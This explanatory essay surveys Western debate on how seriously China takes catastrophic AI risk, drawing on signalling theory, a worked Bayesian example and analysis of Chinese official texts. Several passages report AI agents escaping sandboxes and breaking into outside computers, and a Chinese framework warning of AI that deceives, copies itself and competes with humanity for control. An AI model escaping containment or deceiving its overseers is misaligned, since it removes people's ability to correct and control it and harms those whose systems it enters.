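# How seriously does China take catastrophic AI risk? The Western debate

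## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Western analysts, officials and AI companies disagree about whether China's leaders fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or talk about safety mainly to gain standing and slow a rival. The answer affects what the United States should do. American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems in the world, and neither government wants to slow down alone. The two countries could slow down together if China were willing to restrain itself, but otherwise American restraint might only give China the lead.

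The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for a collective slowdown until safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, points out that American companies know they cannot slow down alone, because China would have to slow down too. The American and Chinese governments both refused, as the consultancy Trivium China noted on its podcast. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes meeting many people around the AI industry who said they had no expertise on China and then defended an American strategy that depends on a judgment about China.

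### The risks and the terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting, society-wide harm. One route is misuse. Terrorists might use a capable model to mount cyberattacks or design a biological weapon. Another is accident, where a system does damage that nobody intended. For example, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, some of which will be wrong. The debate about China focuses mostly on a third route, loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

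Small escapes have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that such escapes are not limited to American models. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox, or sealed-off testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The institute is one of several AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

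Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match skilled people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which some fear could run too fast for people to supervise. An open-weight model is one whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify. Chinese developers increasingly release their models this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed.

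Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used one of these terms, "super intelligence" (SI), to mean AI in general. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported plans for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. This is therefore a dialogue about AI, and its name does not show that either side expects machines smarter than people. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "SI" should not act autonomously in major military actions, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explained that he meant AI.

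The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may deal with a model that escapes human control, a foreign cyberattack or speech that threatens the Communist Party. The English word a translator picks can make the document look closer to Western safety concerns than it is, or further away.

### Four parts of seriousness

People who ask whether China takes AI risk seriously usually have one of four questions in mind: whether its government believes the danger is real, how high it ranks the danger among its other worries, whether it would make sacrifices such as delaying products or accepting a weaker position against a rival to reduce the danger, and whether it can carry out what it promises. Outsiders can judge the last only through verification, which means checking without relying on the government's word.

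China's written warnings about AI risk can go much further than its laws. The third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, warns that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control, The Korea Times reports. Yet no Chinese law requires developers to test whether a model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

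The state can already make companies test their models, so inability does not explain the omission. Most new models for public use must pass a battery of government tests before release. Chan describes the rules behind these tests as aimed chiefly at political and social risks, so the state has chosen to use its power mostly on other dangers. On this evidence, China rates high on stated belief and capacity to regulate, but a good deal lower on priority and the burdens it imposes.

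The same distinction applies to Washington. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the American government sees AI as risky, but that its leaders put technological competition first when they think about China.

### Who "China" is

Xi and the top leaders of the Communist Party set the priorities, and Xi has said publicly that AI must remain under human control. Below them, several ministries have different roles in AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the safety frameworks. The Ministry of State Security runs the country's main civilian intelligence service, and its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September about the danger American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. The industry ministry and the state's economic planners want AI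 adopted across the economy, but in May 2026 they joined the internet regulator in a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own interest in AI. It expects what it calls "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is central to weapons, command and decision-making. Liao told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

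The dispute also involves companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. They express different views, and sometimes the same person does too. Thompson writes that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to be devoted to building AGI. Liang also co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

Among the scientists, Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, gives warnings as strong as any made in the West. He wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the hidden danger of human extinction is growing by the day. Others, such as Zhou Bowen, work much closer to the state. Zhou runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and chairs the working group on AI safety in TC260, a national standards committee. The newsletter ChinaTalk considers the working group arguably the most consequential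 AI safety body in China.

A Western reader who quotes Zeng and another who quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman can both be accurate while describing different people. Zeng's fear is good evidence of Zeng's own views, but it is evidence about Chinese policy only if someone can show that it reaches the people who decide that policy.

### The partner reading and the rival reading

On the partner reading, China's leaders share enough of the fear to cooperate on reducing the risk. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, a safety research and consulting group based in Beijing and Singapore, comes close to this view. He says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng told CBS News that the two countries could share cybersecurity practices,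 work to keep AI out of terrorists' hands and open low-level talks on technical information. Wang adds that many Chinese firms accept the need for regulation.

Little of this amounts to a claim that China would slow down. Ng herself doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Beijing. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. China would need its own motive for this, but would not have to be a partner.

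The rival reading is that China uses safety language mainly for advantage and would not restrain itself. American politicians rely on the second claim. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed AI legislation would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Their position rests on the race argument, the claim that the United States must not slow AI development because China would overtake it. None of the three was discussing what Chinese leaders believe, and the race argument does not require a view on it. Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts part of the premise. He writes that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

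The best evidence for the claim about motives comes from Chinese state media. After Amodei's appeal, the *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, accused him of following a Cold War playbook, CNA reports, and then argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise the risk of loss of control. This safety argument plainly serves China's commercial and diplomatic interests. But a government can use a fear as a bargaining point and still have the fear, and a newspaper editorial is weak evidence of what Xi thinks. Beijing also suspects Washington of using safety to gain an advantage, which is what the rival reading alleges about Beijing. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, called the slowdown proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

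Some officials act on both readings. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent has said it is all over if America loses AI to China. Yet before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent promoted talks with Beijing on testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, while warning against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

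Both readings also depend on how far behind China is. Most estimates put the best Chinese models roughly seven to nine months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. Late that year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might reach nine months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a much smaller figure, but it comes from a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison of scores on a single benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4, and does not translate into months.

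People who fear a Chinese lead see a US lead of months as thin. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls it "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the anxiety no longer depends on the measured size of the lead.

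The lag is also a reason to expect Chinese attitudes to change. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the kind of risk that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks". If Chinese AI isn't that advanced yet, mild concern today is weak evidence of how concerned China will be in a year.

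### Views in between

Chan argues that China does fear AI, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Its policymakers worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the Party line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, children's safety, emotional dependence on machines, and unrest that could grow into a movement able to topple the Party. He writes that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but think runaway progress is a long way off because their computing power is limited. Officials seem to agree, so neither would have much reason to slow down for a crisis they do not expect soon. Chan sees limited signs that Chinese and American fears now overlap on cyberattacks and on AI that operates beyond human control.

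Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics would dispute part of that. He told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and acknowledged that he is an outlier in thinking so. He said the firms see themselves as fast followers who can borrow the safety work that American labs do first. Qian adds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI arriving through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans picture a sudden explosion in software. If Chorzempa is right, Chan's description may fit Chinese officials better than it fits the companies.

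Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. On this view, Beijing's refusal to slow down shows what it has to lose but little about what it fears. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models, and open release has become a geopolitical position. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change China's calculation on open models. Its handling of COVID-19 suggests to her that it would then close itself off and not share what had happened, so even a badly frightened China might make a poor partner.

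ChinaTalk argued in October 2026 that China lacks money and institutions for work on AI risk more than it lacks belief in the risk. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI risk has almost nowhere to work on it outside an underfunded doctorate or a handful of posts. The largest bodies that do safety work are state-backed and have other missions. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, began in 2025 as a network of people already employed by universities and state institutes, with no budget or staff of its own. Foreign donors could not easily make up the shortfall. Chinese law requires foreign nonprofits to register or work through an approved local partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities, and ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for acting on AI risk.

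## When words and acts count as evidence of concern

A Chinese official who fears losing control of AI and one who only wants America to slow down could give the same speech. To tell them apart, an outsider has to ask how likely each was to give it. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the Cold War, and both sides of the China debate use their ideas, often without saying so. An American who dismisses a Chinese declaration as mere words is arguing about signals, and so is one who takes a Chinese regulation as proof that Beijing is concerned.

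### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an early distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Snyder (2000) explains in *Robert Jervis*, a signal is an expression of intent that is easy to make, such as a promise. An index is evidence about how a state will behave that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of the state's basic character. Snyder writes that scholars now commonly call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals".

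A "costly" signal, in the sense used here, is an act that an insincere sender would be much less willing to perform than a sincere one. A "cheap" signal is about equally easy for both, so it is weak evidence of intentions. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) measures a signal's credibility by how much a dishonest sender would lose by sending it. The amount of money spent can therefore be misleading. A government that cared only about winning would happily spend billions on an AI laboratory, even one with "safety" in its name, but it would hate to delay its best model by six months, though the delay might cost far less money.

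An index can be something other than a message, such as how many people work on a problem and whom they report to. CnAISDA began without its own budget or staff, which is some evidence of low priority, whatever its founders say about their aims. But governments can stage an index once they know what foreigners look for, a kind of manipulation Jervis also studied. An institute that exists mainly to give foreign visitors someone to meet may look much the same from abroad as one that works on the problem.

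Words can carry information too. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows how even purely verbal threats can do this. A threat may damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make it. Similarly, a Chinese statement that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would be much better evidence of concern than a warning about American models, because the admission would embarrass Beijing and the warning would not.

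### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they break their word, usually an "audience cost", the punishment the public at home inflicts on a leader who backs down. Or they can sink costs by incurring them now, as when they mobilise troops. A leader who means to keep a promise expects to lose nothing by tying his hands. Sunk costs fall on honest and dishonest senders alike, so they help an observer only if the dishonest sender is less willing to bear them.

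Xi Jinping would find it hard to make a credible commitment on AI safety. He faces no competitive election and the Party controls the press, so few people at home could punish him for dropping a safety promise. Democratic leaders may not do much better because, as Yoder points out, voters are often hawkish and have little reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. Some experiments found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, and others found none for assurances, but a 2025 survey experiment found that audience costs could make assurances credible. Foreign partners could punish a broken promise instead, but only if they cared about it and could withstand a falling-out with the country that made it.

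Sinking costs has a different weakness, because money already spent does not change what a government will want to do next year. China could pay for a large safety programme, gain goodwill from it and then race anyway.

### Reassuring a rival

Much of the theory deals with threats, where a state wants to look tougher than it may be. A China that wanted American cooperation on AI would need to look safer, and scholars call this reassurance. Andrew Kydd (2000) worked out when costly signals can reassure a distrustful state. In his model, these signals work between trustworthy states if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal of Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A leader who planned to exploit American goodwill would have been reluctant to give up those positions.

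Scholars disagree about how often this can work. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe two camps. One holds that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two harmless states end up competing. The other holds that a harmless state should always be able to find a signal costly enough to be credible and safe enough to send.

Yoder thinks reassurance is possible but harder than making a threat credible, partly because rising powers have a strong motive to pretend. A rising state with hostile aims does best to cooperate while it is weak, since open hostility could provoke others into holding it back. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers could learn little from this because a hostile China would have behaved the same way.

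Reassuring others can also be risky for a sincere state. Cutting its forces makes it more vulnerable, even if it never meant to attack anyone. China would face the same problem if it truly feared AI and slowed down alone.

Who gains from a proposal also matters. When Chinese officials call for American restraint, they are asking for something China would want anyway, because it is behind. Accepting a mutual freeze that left China seven months behind would be much harder to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage.

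A dishonest government will accept any sacrifice smaller than what it expects to gain from being believed. If a show of concern could persuade the United States to slow down for a year, Beijing could benefit from shelving a model or two even if the concern were fake. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the same problem for the United States, asking how it could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state might gain so much from such AI that it would accept almost any sacrifice to look restrained until it had the advantage. They add that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones. Even an excellent signal from Xi in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence about China in 2032.

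### Costly signals for AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It added two mechanisms to Fearon's pair, both from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which derived them from when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. The examples in this table are CSET's.

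| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

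The paper has three case studies, on military AI, on American support for "democratic AI" and on how companies release language models. Its example of restraint by a company is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The case on democratic AI shows how a signal can harm its sender more than intended. By tying AI to human rights, Washington risked a breach with partners that did not share those values and exposed itself to charges of hypocrisy.

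CSET counts policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways for a government to tie its own hands. This is generous in China's case, because a statement is little evidence of concern if nobody can punish the government for ignoring it. CSET warns that companies may judge potential losses differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal when they lack the context to judge it.

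Quek also ran experiments on how people respond to the four mechanisms. With three of them, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. With the fourth, reducible costs, even a small cost made a signal more credible. If officials in Washington react as Quek's participants did, Beijing could make a series of mildly inconvenient gestures and get almost no credit for them. But the experiments measured whether people believed a signal, so they don't show that an unpersuasive one is insincere.

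### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into arithmetic. It gives the probability that a claim is true after some new evidence:

P(serious, given the evidence) = P(evidence if serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(evidence)

The denominator is the total chance of seeing the evidence, whether or not China is serious. Here, "serious" means that China's leaders believe in the danger and would make real sacrifices to reduce it. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

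Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that China is serious about catastrophic AI risk. She thinks a serious China would have a 90% chance of signing an international declaration on AI risk, and that an unserious China would still have a 70% chance because signing is easy and looks good. In 1,000 cases that fit her estimates, China is serious in 300 and signs in 270 of those. It is unserious in 700 and signs in 490 of those. A serious China therefore accounts for 270 of the 760 signatures, so a signature raises her estimate from 30% to about 36%.

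Now suppose China adopts a binding rule that allows regulators to halt a leading model. The analyst gives this a 40% chance if China is serious and 5% if it isn't. China would then adopt the rule in 120 of the 300 serious cases and 35 of the 700 unserious ones, so her estimate that China is serious rises to about 77%.

| What the analyst sees | Chance if serious | Chance if not serious | Her estimate, starting from 30% |
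|---|---|---|---|
| China signs the declaration | 90% | 70% | about 36% |
| China refuses to sign | 10% | 30% | about 13% |
| China adopts the binding rule | 40% | 5% | about 77% |
| China adopts no such rule | 60% | 95% | about 21% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns, which is only 1.3 to 1 for the signature but 8 to 1 for the rule. The analyst thinks even a serious China probably wouldn't adopt the rule, but adopting it would still be strong evidence that China is serious. She learns more from a refusal to sign than from a signature, because almost any government would sign. If China signs but doesn't adopt the rule, her estimate falls slightly, to about 26%, assuming the two decisions are independent once she knows whether China is serious.

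Ten similar speeches by Chinese officials are little more evidence than one, because officials repeat approved language. Suppose each speech, taken alone, is as likely as the signature was, with a 90% chance if China is serious and a 70% chance if it isn't. Counting the speeches as independent evidence would raise the estimate from 30% to about 84%, higher than the binding rule would. But once the first official has used a phrase, the other nine will probably use it whether or not China is serious, so their speeches add almost nothing and the estimate should stay near 36%. Evidence against concern can be overcounted in the same way, since ten missing safety rules may all follow from one decision to put economic growth first. A speech would count for more if it came from a ministry with different interests or departed from the approved wording.

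Evidence may not end the dispute, because analysts can start from different estimates. A second analyst who starts at 70% and accepts all the same chances would still be at about 60% after seeing no binding rule, while the first would be at 21%. They may also disagree about the chances themselves.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

The example's 5% holds only if an unserious China would have almost no other reason to adopt the rule. In practice, one act can serve safety, censorship and industrial policy at once. The power to stop models before release would also let the state block political speech or favour a national champion. If an unserious China had a 30% chance of adopting the rule for such reasons, the rule would raise the first analyst's estimate only to about 36%, no more than the signature did.

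Yoder describes the same problem in the South China Sea. China may want control there for natural resources, military power, command of trade routes or national identity. Some of these motives threaten American interests much more than others, and China has an incentive to claim the less threatening ones. Motives are even harder to separate in AI because so much of it has both civilian and military uses. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general-purpose models make it cheaper to turn civilian systems to military use, so outsiders find it harder to tell why a state is building them. Research on keeping models under human control is also ambiguous, since it would help an army that wanted reliable weapons.

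Outsiders often can't see how much Chinese officials or companies give up for safety. A foreign reader can find the text of a rule without knowing whether officials enforce it or how hard companies fought it. Regulators might quietly tell a company to hold back a model, a sacrifice that nobody abroad would see. They might also have the power to halt a model and never use it.

Secrecy makes this worse. A state might hide good safety work because it reveals what its models can do, or because the work belongs to the military. It might also hide that it does no such work. Silence is consistent with either case, so it should change an estimate very little. Openness has drawbacks too, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists the tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs of costly signals.

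Timing may be the largest difficulty in China's case. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese officials think runaway progress is a long way off, even a serious China may see no reason to make sacrifices yet. In the example, suppose such a China had only a 10% chance of adopting the binding rule now. The rule's absence would then lower the estimate only from 30% to about 29%, so it would be almost no evidence. But a government that never intended to make sacrifices could also say that the time had not come. That explanation becomes less convincing if the danger draws closer and the government still does nothing.

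Observers' own biases also affect how they read the evidence. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous the data, the more people's existing theories shape how they interpret them. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that biases and organisational habits affect which indicators people treat as credible, so a country's leaders and its intelligence agencies may watch different ones. Because the evidence about China is ambiguous, Americans' views of how seriously Beijing takes AI risk may partly reflect what they already thought of Beijing.

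### From the cheapest signal to the costliest

The list below ranks the signals China could send by how much an insincere government would give up to send each one. The ranking is rough, and the sacrifices would change with circumstances. For example, halting a model would be a bigger sacrifice if China were about to take the lead.

1. General warnings. Almost any government could issue speeches and white papers about AI risk, and they bind nobody.

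2. Signatures and memberships. Joining a declaration or an international body costs little unless it brings duties. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that institutions can work either as commitments or as costly signals, but a body that asks nothing of its members can hardly do either.

3. Awkward admissions. China could promptly report a serious incident involving one of its own models, at some cost to its reputation.

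4. Lasting money and staff. A safety institute with its own budget and the freedom to publish unwelcome results would cost more than a conference, though a large state could still afford it for show.

5. Binding rules, and especially their use. A law that lets regulators halt a leading model for safety reasons is a stronger signal than an institute. Stopping a valuable Chinese model under that law, with no political or industrial motive in sight, would be stronger still.

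6. Foreign inspection. China could let outsiders check its most capable models and the data centres that train them. Patell and Guest explain that inspectors would need to confirm that the known systems lacked the forbidden abilities and that no secret systems existed. The second task might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

7. Restraint that is hard to reverse. China could put valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke an agreement, or give up the means to build certain systems. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a later breach very difficult or impossible. They discuss these measures as promises the United States might make, and they regard both as speculative. An insincere government would have the most to lose from such a step, but a sincere one might refuse it too, because it would have to trust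 its rival not to take advantage.

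## How Western analysts read Chinese official texts

Official texts sit near the bottom of that ranking, but Western analysts still read them closely because the Party also uses speeches and articles to tell its own officials what matters. A phrase that has no consequences for Beijing abroad can still change what a ministry works on. Analysts disagree about how to tell when that has happened, and they argue mostly over a few texts from September 2025 to November 2026.

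### Weighing a Party text

Western analysts first consider a text's rank. Xi's speeches outrank everything else, and officials at every level have to study and repeat them. Documents from central Party and government bodies come next, followed by articles signed by ministers. The most authoritative publications are *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi*, its theoretical journal. But a scholar's article in either one shows only that the editors found the idea acceptable.

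Analysts also consider whom a text was written for. Foreign Ministry spokesmen and the English edition of the *Global Times* address foreigners. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the school that trains senior Party officials, is written for those officials, so a warning there is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. But Party editors can assume that foreigners also see some domestic texts, such as the *Qiushi* articles that the newsletter Sinocism publishes in English translation.

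A risk that opens a speech is probably a higher priority than one listed near the end. Finally, analysts check whether ministries later repeat the phrase in their own directives, since repetition suggests that somebody expects them to act on it.

Outsiders often work from official summaries of Chinese leaders' meetings. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in 2025, the most extensive public account was a report by the state news agency Xinhua, according to *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum in which experts interpreted the report's "carefully crafted language". Readers can learn from such a report what the leaders chose to publish, but not what they argued about in the room.

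Translation can also mislead readers. In 2017 a reader could safely take Beijing's term *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that "AGI" is now the better translation, because the current Five-Year Plan distinguishes the term from general-purpose large models.

"Controllable" is also ambiguous. *Kekong* can describe a machine that people can restrain, but *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Yang Jianlei (2026) uses the longer phrase for chips and other key components in *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* Writers who fear runaway AI use the word *shikong*, "out of control". An analyst who counts every "controllable" as a sign of concern about catastrophe will mistakenly include many passages about industrial policy.

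### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi said at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also said AI should always be under human control, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). In his next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism of American limits on chip exports.

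Kyle Chan reads Xi's language as a sign of growing concern. In *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, he told the Los Angeles Times that Xi had mentioned technological loss of control as a risk in a high-profile speech that month, and that the issue was appearing more often in official speeches and documents. Xi outranks every other source, so officials now have permission, and perhaps a duty, to discuss the danger.

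Sceptics can point out that Xi was speaking at an international conference and that risk came second among his four themes, after openness and innovation. He also tied human control to a complaint about American policy. Hardly any leader would object to keeping AI under human control, so the sentence alone is little evidence of what he would give up for it.

Two commentaries on *Qiushi*'s website show how differently Party writers could develop the same speech. The first, *Letting the AI Thoroughbred Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), appeared two days later to explain the line about the horse. It listed biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and widening gaps in development as risks, but not machines escaping human control.

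The second, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), appeared on 24 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong began by saying that something humanity had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong then used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine programmed only to make paper clips ends up consuming the Earth, to argue that an AI can be dangerous without malice if it pursues one goal persistently and has enough tools. The article quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, gave Yann LeCun's dissenting view, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

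Zhong then blamed America, arguing that its market-led approach paid too little attention to safety and that the Hugging Face attack proved this. The commentary ended with Xi's line about national security.

Zhong could have embarrassed OpenAI without mentioning the paper clips, Hinton or LeCun. The commentary was also teaching Chinese readers an argument about loss of control that applies to any country's models. But Zhong mentioned no Chinese model, and a warning about a rival's accident is easy to make. The commentary is therefore decent evidence that Party editors consider the fear respectable, but weak evidence that they see it as a problem for China's own companies.

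### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most explicit official language on loss of control is in a technical document, the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025. In it, the internet regulator warned that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence and then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and start "competing with humanity for control", in the translation that Mint quotes.

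According to the same account, the regulator published the third version on 14 September 2026. It now described AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive, and it added the warning about a self-accelerating trend. The regulator had written about the future in 2025, but by 2026 it was partly describing things it believed were already happening.

The framework appeared only two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The regulator updates it every year and could hardly have written a new version over a weekend, so the warning was not a reply to him. The framework is also written for Chinese developers by a body with power over them, which makes it better evidence than a speech to foreign guests.

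A sceptic would answer that the framework covers many dangers and that the specialists who draft it read Western research, so a paragraph about self-replicating AI may reflect foreign scientists' fears without showing that any senior leader shares them. The framework is also guidance, so including a risk commits nobody to much. The updates are slight evidence that officials didn't include the passage for show, since they would then have had little reason to revise it. But they might just have been keeping up with the research. The framework shows that the regulator's experts understand the danger, but not how far up the hierarchy their concern goes.

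### Chen Yixin's essay

On 13 September, state media published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Western readers disagree about it more than about any other text, and even news summaries differ on where he thinks the danger from AI comes from. The Los Angeles Times said he warned that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) said he warned that hostile use of AI could endanger "political, institutional and ideological security" and expose weaknesses in critical systems. Mint said he saw threats to Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited AI.

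These dangers have different remedies. If AI itself may get out of control, China's own models are a danger to China, and slowing their development would make the country safer. If the danger is an enemy with better AI, China should build better AI too. Chen called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, which sounds more like worry about an enemy's AI.

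An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the essay accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. If that is true, it would answer the usual objection that official texts are for show. But the official was anonymous, and the newspaper did not report the basis for the claim. Trump's advisers were also divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, so the official may have made the remark to help one side. It is also unclear from the remark which risks Chinese leaders discuss in private.

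In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reads the essay as primarily about political security, meaning the protection of Party rule. Louis Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) takes a similar view of Chinese policy as a whole, arguing that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) contrasts Chen's worry about the Party's grip on power with American worries about human survival.

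Lee's reading fits what Chen emphasised. But Chen runs the ministry that guards against subversion and foreign spies, and he would probably put political security first whatever his colleagues feared most. His priorities are therefore better evidence of his ministry's role than of how Xi ranks the dangers.

The official and Lee could both be right. China's leaders may privately fear AI, mainly because it could threaten their own rule. Chen's essay can't settle whether that fear would extend to uncontrollable AI, which is a question about the regime.

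Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, accepts that the Party would not want an uncontrollable AI that undermined it. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing saw this as a problem for international negotiation, particularly while it believed it was behind. His objection would hold even if Chen were proven sincere, because a government that fears AI can still decide to protect itself on its own.

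Fu Xiaoqiang made a related argument on the front page of *Study Times* in November. Fu heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the intelligence services. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wrote that technology was advancing faster than the institutions that should supervise it. He worried about deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms that could interfere with state decisions, and told officials to prepare for the worst.

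Fu's main remedy was more AI, in the form of a national network that would combine data from different state bodies and watch for technological, financial and biological threats in real time. He also wanted faster legislation on AI and stronger central Party leadership over security. Fu was writing for officials, so his alarm is hard to explain as a bid for foreign approval. But his alarm seems to be mostly about enemies and unrest, and it gives China a reason to build AI faster.

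### Which *Qiushi*?

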